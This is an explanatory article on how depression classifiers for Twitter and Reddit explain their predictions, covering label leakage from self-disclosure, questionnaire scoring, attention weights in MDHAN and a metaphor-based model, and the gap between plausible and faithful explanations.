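# How depression classifiers explain their predictions: attention, clinical knowledge, questionnaires, and the gap between words and symptoms

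## Depression classifiers and what their explanations claim

A depression classifier is a computer model that uses what a person has written or said to assign a depression label or severity score to the person or the text. Many research systems work on public posts from Twitter or Reddit, and others work on transcripts of clinical interviews. Researchers build them because many people with depression never reach a clinician. In *Explainable depression symptom detection in social media*, Bao, Pérez and Parapar (2024) report that more than 60% do not seek professional help, and they blame stigma. They want such models to support clinicians, who would still make the diagnosis.

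A clinician who receives only the word "depressed" from a classifier cannot tell what the prediction is based on. Many classifiers therefore come with an explanation: highlighted words, a ranking of the user's posts, a list of linked medical concepts, or the questionnaire items that best match what the user wrote. These explanations can look alike on a screen but mean quite different things. In *Heterogeneous Subgraph Network with Prompt Learning for Interpretable Depression Detection*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) objected that earlier explanations stay at the level of language and do not properly connect posts with symptoms.

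### Inputs, outputs and the F1 score

On Twitter, the input is usually a user's posts over some weeks or months, sometimes with behavioural counts, such as how many posts the user sends in each hour of the day. A typical model turns each post into a list of numbers, combines these lists into one representation of the user, and computes the probability that the user belongs to the depressed group. If the probability is above a threshold, often 0.5, the model labels the user "depressed". Training adjusts the model until its outputs fit the known labels of a set of users. Researchers then test it on users they held back from training.

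The usual measure is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged users who carry the depressed label. Recall is the share of users with that label whom the model flags. Take 200 users, 50 of whom carry the label, and a model that flags 60 people, 45 of them correctly. Its precision is 45/60 = 0.75 and its recall is 45/50 = 0.90. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = (2 × 0.75 × 0.90) / (0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.82

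F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, stays close to the lower of the two. A model that flags all 200 users has perfect recall but a precision of 0.25, so its F1 is only 0.40.

How a paper averages F1 across groups also matters. Bucur, Podină and Dinu (2021), in *A Psychologically Informed Part-of-Speech Analysis of Depression in Social Media*, tested a simple classifier on 79 depressed Reddit users and 741 controls. Its weighted F1, in which each group counts according to its size, was 78.37%, while its macro-F1, in which both groups count equally, was 51.93%. Controls make up nine tenths of the users, so the weighted figure mostly reflects how well the classifier does on them.

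Every one of these numbers measures agreement with the labels, so a good deal hangs on where the labels come from.

### Labels from self-disclosure

One of the most widely used sources is a Twitter dataset from *Depression Detection via Harvesting Social Media* (Shen, Jia and colleagues, 2017). Users were labelled from their tweets, without a clinical examination. A user counts as depressed if at least one tweet matches a pattern such as "I've been diagnosed depression", and as not depressed if no tweet contains the string "depress". A positive label of this kind is called a self-disclosure label, and the tweet that triggers it is the anchor post. The dataset has changed over the years. The version Chen and colleagues describe has 2,558 depressed users with 1.2 million tweets and 5,304 non-depressed users with 2.6 million, plus 58,810 unlabelled candidates whom they left out.

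The rule is cheap and works at a scale that clinical interviews cannot match. But a one-line program that flags anyone who has ever typed "depress" would score an F1 of 1 on the raw data, because every positive user has typed it and no negative user has. The program would detect talk about depression without measuring anyone's mood, and a neural network trained on the same data could learn the same shortcut.

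Chen and colleagues delete the anchor posts because these tweets could introduce "bias or leakage". Their model reaches an F1 of 0.979 with the anchor posts and 0.950 without them. Deleting them removes the most blatant leak, but a person who once announced a diagnosis may well mention depression in other tweets, while the selection rule guarantees that no control ever does. In *Hierarchical Attention Network for Explainable Depression Detection on Twitter*, Han, Mao and Cambria (2022) went further and removed the diagnosis statements and every word containing "depress", "diagnos", "anxiety", "bipolar" or "disorder". Their model's average F1 on the validation data fell from 0.973 to 0.928.

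An F1 of 0.928 is still very high. The model may respond to signs of low mood that need no diagnostic vocabulary, or to related vocabulary that a list of five strings misses, such as drug names. There is evidence from Reddit for both. Bucur and colleagues studied a dataset whose makers had removed mentions of diagnosis, and whose controls included some people active in the depression forum. The nouns that distinguished depressed users still included "depression", "anxiety" and "therapist", alongside words for friends and family, while the controls wrote more about politics. *Depression and Self-Harm Risk Assessment in Online Forums* (2017) describes a dataset designed to contain no terms for depression or diagnosis, and there the phrases that counted most towards a "depressed" verdict often suggested a negative sentiment or outlook.

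Self-disclosure labels have a second weakness that deletion does not fix. In *Deep Temporal Modelling of Clinical Depression through Social Media Text*, Farruque, Goebel and colleagues (2022) manually reviewed the disclosures in their subset of the Shen data. They excluded sarcasm, song lyrics and statements in which users doubted their diagnosis, and looked for recent diagnoses. Only about 20% of the users remained as genuine candidates for ongoing depression. They also note that the control tweets all come from December 2016, while the depressed users' tweets span 2009 to 2016, so a model could in principle learn to separate the groups by what was in the news.

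Recent studies have measured how much classifiers rely on explicit terms in other data, much of it labelled by the forum where a post appeared. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, found that 39.8% of posts from a depression forum name the condition. When they deleted such names from all four of their categories (depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and suicidal ideation) and retested five models, every model did worse. The macro-F1 of BERT, a standard language model, fell from 0.763 to 0.678, and a fine-tuned three-billion-parameter model's fell from 0.713 to 0.524.

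Masking had smaller effects in other studies. In *Leakage-aware calibrated decision-level fusion for mental-health text classification* (2026), masking condition names lowered the F1 for depression from 0.758 to 0.711. According to the paper, some of this drop may occur because masked posts look unlike anything in the training data. The smallest effect was on *MATCHA* (2026), a Chinese dataset covering several disorders. Masking both disorder names and clinical terms lowered macro-F1 from 0.953 to 0.936 on posts rich in such cues, and from 0.842 to 0.833 on posts with few of them. For video blogs, *DepressionAgent* (2026) reports that removing only the explicit words lowered F1 from 93.20% to 90.93%, while removing the whole sentences around them lowered it to 87.47%.

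Models use the name of the condition when it appears in the data. How much they rely on it varies a lot with the model and dataset, and the name doesn't account for all of the performance in any of these tests. The remaining performance matters most in practice because, as Huynh and Pham argue, an early-warning system is most useful for people who have not yet named their condition. The classifier in *WPG-MoE* (2026) is designed to separate users who disclose a diagnosis from users who don't but whose posts repeatedly show depressive symptoms over time.

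### Symptoms and questionnaires

The definition of depression that clinicians use lists symptoms and doesn't mention vocabulary. The standard one in the United States is in the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders*, or DSM. According to UpToDate's *DSM-5-TR diagnostic criteria for a major depressive episode* (2024), a person must have five or more of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, and these must be a change from how the person functioned before. At least one must be depressed mood or a loss of interest or pleasure. Symptoms that clearly stem from another medical condition do not count. Macmillan's *Diagnosing Major Depressive Disorder*, a textbook table, lists six of the other symptoms in plain words: trouble with appetite or weight, trouble with sleep, physical agitation or lethargy, low energy, feelings of worthlessness or unwarranted guilt, and problems in thinking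 or deciding. The ninth is recurrent thoughts of death or suicide.

A diagnosis therefore depends on how many symptoms there are, how long they last and what the person was like before. A single post rarely establishes these. Bao and colleagues say that their system looks for markers of possible symptoms and does not diagnose, partly because diagnosis depends on timing. Farruque and colleagues tried to approximate the timing by sliding a two-week window along each user's history. In their strict setting, a window could count as a depressive episode only if it contained posts showing low mood or loss of pleasure.

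Questionnaires turn the symptoms into numbers. Three appear repeatedly in work on classifiers: the nine-item Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), the second edition of the Beck Depression Inventory (BDI-II) and Zung's Self-Rating Depression Scale (SDS).

| | PHQ-9 | BDI-II | SDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of items | 9 | 21 | 20 |
| Sample item | "Little interest or pleasure in doing things" | Sadness: the respondent picks one of four statements, from no sadness to unbearable sadness | "I feel down-hearted and blue" |
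| Points per item | 0 to 3 | 0 to 3 | 1 to 4 |
| Range of the total | 0 to 27 | 0 to 63 | 20 to 80 |

People filling in the PHQ-9 rate how often each of nine problems occurred over the past two weeks. *Evaluation of the Teaching Recovery Techniques community-based intervention for unaccompanied refugee youth*, which describes a Swedish trial that used the questionnaire, gives the scoring as 0 for "not at all", 1 for "several days", 2 for "more than half the days" and 3 for "nearly every day". Someone who answers "more than half the days" to four items, "several days" to three and "not at all" to the other two scores 4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 11. Depression is rated mild from 5, moderate from 10, moderately severe from 15 and severe from 20, so a score of 11 is moderate. Studies have found that a cutoff of 10 correctly identifies 71 to 87% of people with major depression and correctly rules it out in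 88 to 95% of those without it.

Ten of the 20 items on the SDS describe something healthy, such as feeling hopeful about the future. These items are scored in reverse, so a person who feels this way most often gets 1 point and a person who feels it least often gets 4. A program that fills in the SDS by treating every strong match between a post and an item as a sign of depression would score those ten items incorrectly.

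All three instruments are also designed for respondents who answer every question. Twitter users mention only what they choose to, so a month of tweets that never mention appetite is not equivalent to a zero on the appetite item.

### What an explanation can claim

Suppose a classifier labels a user depressed and highlights a post about lying awake at night. The highlight could mean that the post looks relevant to depression, that the model's output would have been different without the post, or that the user has insomnia. Any of these can be true while the others are false, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

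Whether a text looks relevant to human readers is a matter of plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to humans. They distinguish it from faithfulness, which is how accurately the explanation reflects the model's reasoning process. Their later paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model's answer is correct.

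Asking experts whether the highlighted words make sense does not test faithfulness, however many experts take part. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who could judge faithfulness directly would already understand the model and need no explanation. Showing that users make better decisions with the explanations does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations and make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the system reached its answers.

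A test of faithfulness has to intervene on the model. The simplest intervention is erasure, which means deleting the words that the explanation ranks highest and seeing whether the output changes. Comprehensiveness measures how much the output changes when those words are deleted, and sufficiency measures how well those words alone reproduce the original output. The masking experiments on depression data also delete words, but the researchers chose which ones. These experiments show what a model relies on across a whole test set, but not whether the highlights on a particular user's posts are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no method will prove faithful on every input, and they want researchers to report degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

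An explanation can be plausible and faithful even if the person does not have the symptom. To establish whether they have it, somebody has to compare the explanation with information about the person, such as a clinician's assessment or a completed questionnaire.

The objection about language and symptoms is a separate one, about what an explanation describes. A linguistic-level explanation points to words, posts, topics or metaphors. A psychological-level explanation describes the person's symptoms, ideally with their severity and duration. These are working definitions, because the field has no settled vocabulary. *Illuminating the Black Box* (Sheu, 2020), a review for psychiatric researchers, found no consensus even on what "interpretability" means.

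The analysis by Bucur and colleagues is a clear example of explanation at the linguistic level. They applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the input features, to their Reddit classifier. A lack of proper nouns contributed most to a prediction of "depressed", and frequent use of "I" and "me" also contributed. Psychologists link heavy use of the first person singular to self-focused attention, which is common in depression. But pronoun counts are not a symptom, and neither the DSM nor the PHQ-9 includes them.

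An invented post shows the two levels side by side:

> Awake till four again, third week running. Skipped band practice, can't see the point of it any more. Therapist on Tuesday.

Suppose a classifier gives this post a 0.86 probability of depression. A linguistic-level explanation might highlight "therapist" with a weight of 0.41, "awake" with 0.20 and "point" with 0.14. A psychological-level explanation might read: "Disturbed sleep, most nights, about three weeks. Possible loss of interest, one instance, duration unknown." The second is more useful to a clinician, who can compare it directly with the DSM criteria and see that it lists at most two of the five required symptoms.

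Suppose that deleting the sentence about the therapist lowers the probability to 0.48, below the threshold, while deleting the first two sentences instead lowers it only to 0.83. The highlight on "therapist" was then faithful. The statement about sleep and interest was more plausible, but it did not describe what changed the prediction. It may still be true of the writer, or the writer may have a newborn at home and a band that is breaking up, and we can't tell which from the post alone.

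## MDHAN: attention weights on words and tweets

Highlights like the one on "therapist" often come from attention weights. An attention weight is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a word or post counts in a weighted sum inside the model. *Explainable depression detection with multi-aspect features using a hybrid deep learning model* (Zogan, Razzak and colleagues, 2022) presents MDHAN (Multi-Aspect Depression Detection with Hierarchical Attention Network), a Twitter classifier built around these weights. MDHAN outputs a label for each user. Its explanation is a map of the user's tweets, on which darker red marks a higher weight.

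MDHAN's design comes from *Hierarchical Attention Networks for Document Classification*, in which Yang, Yang and colleagues (2016) classified documents such as restaurant reviews. Their hierarchical attention network (HAN) combines words into sentences and sentences into a document. MDHAN uses tweets in place of sentences and the user's history in place of the document.

### From words to a user

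MDHAN represents each word as a list of 100 numbers from GloVe, a published collection in which words that occur in similar contexts have similar lists. A recurrent network called a gated recurrent unit (GRU) then processes the tweet one word at a time and keeps a running state. One gate controls how much of the earlier state carries forward, and another controls how much of it the network ignores when processing the next word. MDHAN runs one GRU from left to right and another from right to left, and joins their two states at each word into a single vector, h. The vector at "hurt" therefore also contains information about the surrounding words.

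The attention layer turns the word vectors of a tweet into one tweet vector in three steps. For word number j:

uⱼ = tanh(W hⱼ + b)

aⱼ = exp(uⱼ · c) / Σₖ exp(uₖ · c)

v = Σⱼ aⱼ hⱼ

The first line passes the word's vector through a small layer whose numbers, W and b, the model learns in training. The second line scores each word by comparing the result with a context vector c, then uses the softmax function to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. This line follows Yang and colleagues because the version in the MDHAN paper lacks a symbol in the denominator. The third line multiplies each word vector by its weight and adds up the results. The context vector starts out random and is the same for every tweet once training ends. Yang and colleagues compare it to a fixed query for the informative word.

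Zogan and colleagues illustrate the idea with the tweet "My dad doesn't even seem to believe I'm really hurt!", in which they expect "hurt" to matter most. Take only its last three words and some invented scores:

| Word | Score | exp(score) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| I'm | 0.2 | 1.22 | 0.12 |
| really | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.16 |
| hurt | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.72 |
| Sum | | 10.26 | 1.00 |

The weight on "hurt" is 7.39/10.26 = 0.72, so the tweet vector consists mostly of the vector for "hurt". The weights depend only on the differences between the scores, so lowering all three scores by 4 would not change them. But if "really" also scored 2.0, the weight on "hurt" would drop to 0.46, even though its own score was the same. A weight is therefore relative to the other words in the same tweet. It is also always positive, so it doesn't show whether the word's vector raises or lowers the probability of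 depression, which later layers determine.

MDHAN then repeats the procedure on tweets. Another pair of GRUs processes the tweet vectors in order, a second attention layer gives each tweet a weight, and the weighted sum is the user vector, s. Zogan and colleagues got the best performance with a maximum of 200 tweets per user. If 200 tweets had equal scores, each would have a weight of 0.005, so a tweet with a weight of 0.05 would count ten times as much as the average.

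Yang and colleagues also tested a version of their network that averages the words and sentences instead of weighting them. On six datasets it was between 0.6 and 1.6 percentage points less accurate than the version with attention (67.0% against 68.2% on one set of Yelp reviews, for example), so most of the accuracy came from something other than the learned weights. Zogan and colleagues compare MDHAN with eight other models, but none is a HAN with plain averaging, so their results don't show how much MDHAN's accuracy depends on its attention weights.

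### The branch outside the map

MDHAN has two inputs, a user's tweets and a list of features computed for that user. In *Explainable Depression Detection with Multi-Modalities Using a Hybrid Deep Learning Model* (2020), an earlier version of the paper, the list has 76 numbers in four groups.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Social | Followers, friends and favourites; number and total length of tweets; retweets; number of tweets in each hour of the day |
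| Emotion | Positive, neutral and negative emojis; emotional scores from a list of 1,030 words; first-person pronouns |
| Topic | How strongly each of 25 topics figures in the user's tweets |
| Depression-specific | Mentions of nine symptoms; mentions of antidepressants |

The topics come from latent Dirichlet allocation, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. The symptoms are the nine for depression in DSM-IV, the fourth edition of the diagnostic manual. For each symptom, Zogan and colleagues wrote a few keywords, used word vectors to add similar words, and counted how often these words appeared in a user's tweets.

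This kind of count includes a word whether or not the writer has the symptom. A tweet recommending the film *Insomnia* would presumably add one to the insomnia count. The list of antidepressant names, taken from Wikipedia, has a similar problem. It includes magnesium and SAMe, a supplement that a case-insensitive search would find in every tweet containing the word "same".

A small neural network turns the features into a second vector, p. The final layer multiplies both vectors by learned numbers, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability with the sigmoid function:

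probability = sigmoid(wₚ · p + wₛ · s + b)

The attention map doesn't show the first term, the contribution of the features, so two people can get the same explanation but opposite labels. For example, two people might post the same tweets in the same order, but at different hours and to different numbers of followers. Their user vectors and attention weights would be identical. Suppose the tweets contribute 0.3 to the total and the constant is −0.2. If the features contribute 1.5 for the first person, the total is 1.6 and the probability of depression is 0.83. If they contribute −1.5 for the second, the total is −1.4 and the probability is 0.20.

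This branch also contains the symptom counts, the only part of MDHAN with an explicit category for insomnia or loss of energy. A clinician looking at the red tweets cannot see what the counts were or whether they affected the result.

### What each branch contributes

Zogan and colleagues trained and tested MDHAN on part of the Shen dataset. They dropped users with fewer than ten posts, more than 5,000 followers or tweets in other languages, which left 2,159 users with a depressed label and 2,049 without. They do not mention deleting the anchor posts, so those posts may still be in the data.

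They tested three kinds of text model, each with and without the extra features. One used a pair of GRUs with attention, one a convolutional network (CNN), which picks up short runs of words, and one a HAN. These are the F1 scores:

| Text model | Tweets only | Tweets and features |
|---|---|---|
| GRUs with attention | 0.763 | 0.786 |
| CNN with attention | 0.803 | 0.870 (MCNN) |
| HAN | 0.839 | 0.893 (MDHAN) |

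The features raise the HAN's F1 by 0.054. They raise the CNN's by even more, and the resulting model, MCNN, does better than a HAN that has only the tweets. The tweets are still the more informative input, since a model with only the features did worse than the plain HAN. The attention map therefore covers the more important of the two branches, but the features it leaves out are enough to change some users' labels. Accuracy rises from 0.844 for the plain HAN to 0.895 for MDHAN, or about 43 more correct labels in a test set of 842 users, a fifth of the total.

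The smaller gaps in the table deserve some caution. The 2022 paper reports its results from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. The 2020 version gives the same scores to the third decimal but describes a single split. If the scores come from one split, the accuracy gap between MCNN and MDHAN is about 20 users.

Zogan and colleagues removed the four feature groups one at a time to find out which ones matter. Performance fell when they removed the topics and fell further when they removed the social features. They highlight these two groups in their discussion but say nothing similar about the symptom and antidepressant counts.

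They also tried the reverse, adding one group at a time to the plain HAN. All four groups together did better than any one alone. They conclude from this that every group contributes, but the result doesn't show that. If only the social and topic features were useful and the symptom counts added nothing, the full model would still beat each single-group model, because each of those would lack at least one of the useful groups.

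The social features may work well for reasons that have little to do with symptoms. One feature is the number of tweets. Depressed users in this dataset have about 207 each, while the others have about 659. People with depression may well post less, or the sampling of controls may have favoured busy accounts. In either case, a model can learn that a prolific user is probably a control, and highlighting individual tweets would not show this.

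### The "One in four" tweet

Zogan and colleagues illustrate MDHAN's explanations with one depressed user's tweets. The tweet with the highest weight begins "One in four experience mental illness". Within the tweets, "mental" and "illness" have the highest weights, and they also list "patients" and "therapies" among the words that contribute most. They present this as a success because the attention weights rank such tweets above unrelated ones.

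"One in four" is a campaign slogan and the title of a magazine. Ginn and Horder (2012), in *"One in four" with a mental health problem*, trace the slogan's use in government speeches, health service publications, and a banner on the website of the British charity Time to Change. They point out that it is often unclear what the figure refers to, since some campaigns apply it to a lifetime and others to a single year.

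The top tweet opens with a claim about how common mental illness is in a population. The claim is not about the writer or specifically about depression. It meets none of the DSM criteria, as it mentions no low mood, trouble with sleep or appetite, or period of time. Someone with depression might post it, but so might a psychiatric nurse or a volunteer for the charity. The example about the father who doesn't believe his child is hurt does describe the writer's own distress, although being hurt is not one of the nine symptoms either.

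The tweet may still be good evidence for the label. People who announce a diagnosis on Twitter are probably more likely than others to share material about mental health, and the controls had never tweeted the string "depress". *A Multimodal Framework for Depression Detection during Covid-19 via Harvesting Social Media* (Anshul, Pranav and colleagues, 2025) reports this kind of sharing in a newer Twitter dataset of 760 depressed users and 760 controls. Depressed users linked to pages including one from the charity Anxiety UK and a list of children's books about mental health. Giving the classifier the headings of linked pages raised its F1 from 0.905 to 0.919. A link to a reading list helps predict the label even though it is not a symptom.

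Training a HAN does not favour symptoms over topics if topics separate the groups. When Yang and colleagues trained theirs to sort questions from Yahoo Answers by subject, it gave high weights to "zebra", "camouflage" and "predator" in a science question, which was right for the task. If the depressed group on Twitter differs partly in talking about mental illness, a network that has learned its task well should give high weights to "mental" and "illness".

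Cleaning the tweets may have made it harder to tell a personal statement from a mention of a topic. Zogan and colleagues removed common words with the NLTK programming toolkit, and give "the" and "an" as examples. NLTK's standard English list of common words also contains "I", "my" and "not". If they used that list unchanged, the attention layers never received the word "my", which distinguishes "my illness" from "illness". First-person pronouns would then have reached the model only through the feature branch, as totals for each user.

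At most, attention weights could explain why the model assigned a label, and researchers dispute whether they do even that. The paper makes a stronger claim, that tweets with high attention weights "likely explain why a user is depressed". That depends on the person's life and health, and a model trained on self-disclosure labels has no information about these beyond the tweets and the features.

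In another part of the case study, Zogan and colleagues collected the tweets associated with five symptoms (suicidal ideation, worthlessness, loss of energy, insomnia and depressed mood) and drew a word cloud for each, with frequent words in larger type. The clouds summarise vocabulary across many users and contain no attention weights, so a clinician can't use them to identify a particular user's symptoms. In their conclusion, the researchers list supporting evidence for each DSM-IV criterion as future work.

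In a later paper, *NarrationDep*, Zogan, Razzak and colleagues (2024) grouped similar tweets into clusters, added attention weights for the clusters, and reached an F1 of 0.916 on the same number of users from the Shen data. They acknowledge that detection may be easier when people tweet about issues related to their disorder, and that openly diagnosed users may not represent undiagnosed ones.

The weights sum to one for every user, so users without depression also have a top tweet, which also limits the map's use as a sign of illness. Suppose a control user has three tweets, "Bridge closed again", "New phone finally arrived" and "Happy birthday Sam", with scores of 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. The softmax weights are 0.34, 0.41 and 0.25, so the map shows the tweet about the phone in the darkest red.

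If someone has 200 despairing tweets with the same high score, each gets a weight of 0.005, about one eightieth of the weight on the phone. A symptom that recurs nightly is more important to a diagnosis than one that appears once, but each further tweet about it takes attention weight from the others. To notice the recurrence, a clinician would have to find all the tweets about sleep and add up their weights. Even that total would only be a share of the model's attention and wouldn't measure how badly the person sleeps.

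## Attention on tweets and metaphors

The Twitter classifier that Han and colleagues built puts attention weights on whole tweets and on the metaphors in them. They added the metaphors to pick up signs of depression in people who never name it. Unlike MDHAN, the classifier doesn't weight individual words. Han and colleagues call it HAN, the same name as Yang and colleagues' network, although it lacks that network's word level.

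The idea comes from conceptual metaphor theory, which George Lakoff and Mark Johnson set out in 1980. According to the theory, people understand an abstract concept (the target) through a more concrete one (the source). Someone who says they "spent" two days reading a book is treating time as money, a mapping that linguists write as TIME IS MONEY. Han and colleagues argue that studying such mappings "helps us understand the inner world of people with depression", partly because people often use metaphors without noticing.

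They support this with clinical work, including books on psychotherapy in which metaphors help patients and therapists understand each other. They also cite Roystonn, Teh and colleagues, who interviewed 33 young adults with depression for *Analysis and Interpretation of Metaphors* (2021), sorted their metaphors into five themes and concluded that young adults rely on metaphor to make sense of the illness. More recently, Liang and Deng analysed interviews with 20 teenagers diagnosed with depression in *An Image Schematic Analysis of Conceptual Metaphors of Adolescents' Lived Experiences* (2025). One teenager said that small things like having a bath or a shower "became mountains for me". A clinician could read this as a sign of low energy, one of the nine DSM symptoms of depression.

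Both studies cover only people with depression, so they can't show whether other people's metaphors differ. Studies that allow this comparison have found modest differences. In *Cognitive Representations (Metaphorical Conceptualizations) of PAST, FUTURE, JOY, SADNESS and HAPPINESS*, depressed and non-depressed people rated the accuracy of ready-made sentences about those notions. How metaphorical the sentences were did not strongly separate the groups. In *Validation of the Life Metaphor Questionnaire Among Chinese College Students*, students with more depressive symptoms scored somewhat lower on metaphors of life as fulfilling (correlation −0.27) and very slightly higher on metaphors of life as uncertain (0.08).

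### From a word to a mapping

Han and colleagues extract mappings automatically, with three programs that run one after another:

1. The first labels each word in a tweet as metaphorical or literal.
2. The second paraphrases each metaphorical noun, verb, adjective or adverb. It takes synonyms and broader terms from WordNet, a lexical database, and a language model picks the one that is most probable in the sentence.
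3. The third uses WordNet to abstract both words into general concepts. The paraphrase supplies the target and the original word supplies the source.

Two of the three researchers later used the same method on financial headlines. In *Discovering the Cognition behind Language*, Mao, Du and colleagues illustrate the method with the sentence "That negotiation was a hot potato, hurting both parties". The first program flags "hurting" and the second replaces it with "upsetting". The third turns "upsetting" into FEELING and "hurting" into ILL_HEALTH, which gives the mapping FEELING IS ILL_HEALTH. Their version of the tool also recognises "hot potato" as a metaphor, but it can't produce a mapping for a phrase of several words.

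That is a serious limitation because metaphors often extend beyond single words and make sense only in context, as *Metaphor identification using large language models* (2025) points out. Even if the pipeline handled "mountains" in the teenager's remark well, the mapping would contain only a concept for that word and a concept for its paraphrase. It would leave out the bath and the shower, which make the remark clinically interesting.

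A mapping also doesn't record who has the feeling, or how strongly. Of the paper's examples, FEELING IS ILL_HEALTH looks the most like a description of distress, and it is one of the five highest-weighted mappings for a depressed user. But a sentence about a negotiation produced the same mapping.

### How the encoder weights tweets

BERT, the language model, turns each tweet into a list of 768 numbers. It does the same for each mapping, which it reads as a short piece of text such as "LEVEL IS IMPORTANCE". The classifier takes up to 200 tweets and 200 mappings per user and processes them in two separate encoders with the same design. Each encoder has two layers, and each layer does three things:

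wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ / √768) / Σᵢ exp(q · kᵢ / √768)

q′ = F(Σⱼ wⱼ kⱼ)

kⱼ′ = G(kⱼ)

Here kⱼ is the vector of tweet number j, and q is a query vector, which plays the same role as MDHAN's context vector. The first line compares the query with every tweet and applies a softmax, as in MDHAN. The second adds up the weighted tweets and passes the sum through a small neural layer, F, to make a new query, q′. The third passes each tweet separately through another small layer, G. The second attention layer repeats the procedure with q′ and the new tweet vectors, and the explanation displays the weights from this second layer. The classifier then joins the outputs of the two encoders and computes a label.

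Han and colleagues think these weights are easier to interpret because their model encodes each tweet separately. MDHAN's recurrent network combines information across tweets, so a high weight on a tweet about lunch might be due to the despairing tweet before it. In the newer model, kⱼ′ depends only on tweet j, so a weight of 0.3 means that 0.3 of the weighted sum comes from that tweet.

The separation applies to the vectors and only partly to the weights. The first layer's query is the same for every user, but q′ summarizes all of one user's tweets. Adding a tweet can therefore change how the second layer ranks the others, as well as shrinking their shares. As in MDHAN, a high weight doesn't show which way a tweet moved the prediction.

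Keeping the tweets separate did not seem to reduce accuracy. When Han and colleagues replaced the layer G with a Transformer, which mixes its inputs, F1 on one validation set was 0.976, compared with 0.985 for their own design. With a single layer instead of two, F1 fell to 0.542. Labeling every user as depressed would have scored about 0.68, so the single-layer version may have failed to train.

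The encoder also ignores the order and timing of a user's tweets, because none of the three equations contains a date or a position. Fourteen tweets about sleeplessness would get the same weights whether they were posted on consecutive nights or spread over seven years, though only the first pattern fits the DSM's two-week window.

Unlike MDHAN's feature branch, the metaphors appear in the explanation. But the metaphor weights and the tweet weights each sum to one separately, so a reader can't compare 0.2 on a metaphor with 0.2 on a tweet, or tell whether the metaphors or the tweets mattered more to the label.

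### What the metaphors add to accuracy

Han and colleagues drew five random samples from the Shen dataset, each with the same numbers of depressed users and controls as MDHAN's sample. With the diagnosis statements left in, the average F1 on the test sets was 0.972. They compare this with 0.912 for an earlier model by Zogan and colleagues, other than MDHAN. The 0.912 figure can't be quite right, because the same row gives a precision of 0.909 and a recall of 0.904, and F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it can't exceed both. Those two numbers give an F1 of 0.906.

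They then measured what the metaphors contribute by removing the metaphor encoder. They did this on the original tweets and again on the version without diagnosis statements and explicit terms. These are the average F1 scores on the validation sets:

| | Original tweets | Explicit terms removed |
|---|---|---|
| Tweets and metaphors | 0.973 | 0.928 |
| Tweets only | 0.962 | 0.909 |
| Difference | 0.011 | 0.019 |

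The version with metaphors scored 0.008 to 0.025 higher in all ten comparisons. The gain looks real, although the comparisons are not independent because the samples overlap. Han and colleagues take the larger difference in the right-hand column as a sign that metaphors help when explicit cues are missing, but scores in that column also had more room to improve. Adding metaphors closed 29% of the gap to a perfect score on the original tweets (0.011 out of 0.038) and 21% on the reduced ones (0.019 out of 0.091), so by this measure metaphors help slightly less once the explicit terms are gone.

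It's also unclear whether the gain comes from metaphor. The second encoder gives the classifier extra information about individual words, which are otherwise represented only through one vector per tweet. Han and colleagues do not report a control that puts literal words through the same paraphrasing and abstraction and feeds the resulting concepts to the classifier. If those concepts raised F1 by as much, the benefit would come from the extra detail about words.

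Most of the classifier's performance comes from the tweets, even with the metaphor encoder. It still reaches an F1 of 0.909 without metaphors or explicit terms, so a theory of hidden meaning can explain little of its performance.

### LEVEL IS IMPORTANCE

Han and colleagues illustrate the explanations by listing the five tweets and five mappings with the highest weights for each of two depressed users. The first user's tweets mention allergies, a bad night and nerves before an interview. The second user's are mostly news of violent deaths, including Freddie Gray's after his arrest in Baltimore. The researchers describe the first user as self-soothing and the second as quoting tragic news.

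The mappings are much harder to interpret. The first user's list includes ATHLETE IS AREA and MORPHEME IS EXTREMITY, and the second's includes POSITION IS DISAPPEARANCE. The classifier ranks mappings separately from tweets, so the lists do not show which words these came from. One mapping appears for both users, in first place for one and third for the other: LEVEL IS IMPORTANCE. Han and colleagues suggest that it "may exacerbate depression". Their argument uses a tweet by a depressed user in the dataset, which states that bullying puts transgender students at "a greater risk of suicide". It has six steps:

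1. "Greater" is a metaphor in this tweet.
2. In context it means "higher", which belongs to the concept LEVEL, while its literal meaning belongs to IMPORTANCE, as in "a great work of art".
3. The mapping is characteristic of depressed users.
4. Someone who uses the word in this way perceives the risk as important.
5. This perception makes the person more stressed and anxious.
6. Stress and anxiety lead to more depressive feelings.

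The first two steps, which rely on the pipeline's output and WordNet's definitions, may be wrong. "Greater" can also mean a larger amount, as in "a greater number", and if it does here, the tweet contains no metaphor about importance. The paper thanks two people for evaluating the mappings but does not report how many they judged correct.

The evidence for the third step is the two users' lists and a remark that "great" is common in depressed users' tweets that contain this mapping. There are no counts and no comparison with the controls. "Great" is a very common word, so many controls probably have the mapping too. Counting how many users in each group have it would have been easy, since the pipeline had already processed everyone's tweets.

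The fourth step moves from a word to a state of mind, and the theory has some experimental support here. Mao and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who read about a city's crime as a "wild beast" leaned towards punishment, while those who read about it as a "virus" leaned towards prevention. This shows that a vivid metaphor can influence readers, but not that a writer who types "greater risk" is thinking of importance. Researchers disagree about how far everyday metaphors reflect the way people think, and Mao and colleagues themselves call the interpretation of source concepts "inherently subjective".

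Han and colleagues offer no evidence that the wording makes anyone more anxious. For the link with stress, they cite *Salivary cortisol, stress, anxiety and depression* (Vedhara, Miles and colleagues, 2003), which examines how a hormone in saliva relates to those three conditions. That study is relevant to the sixth step at most. The fifth step, which connects the metaphor to the illness, is supported only by Han and colleagues' own reasoning.

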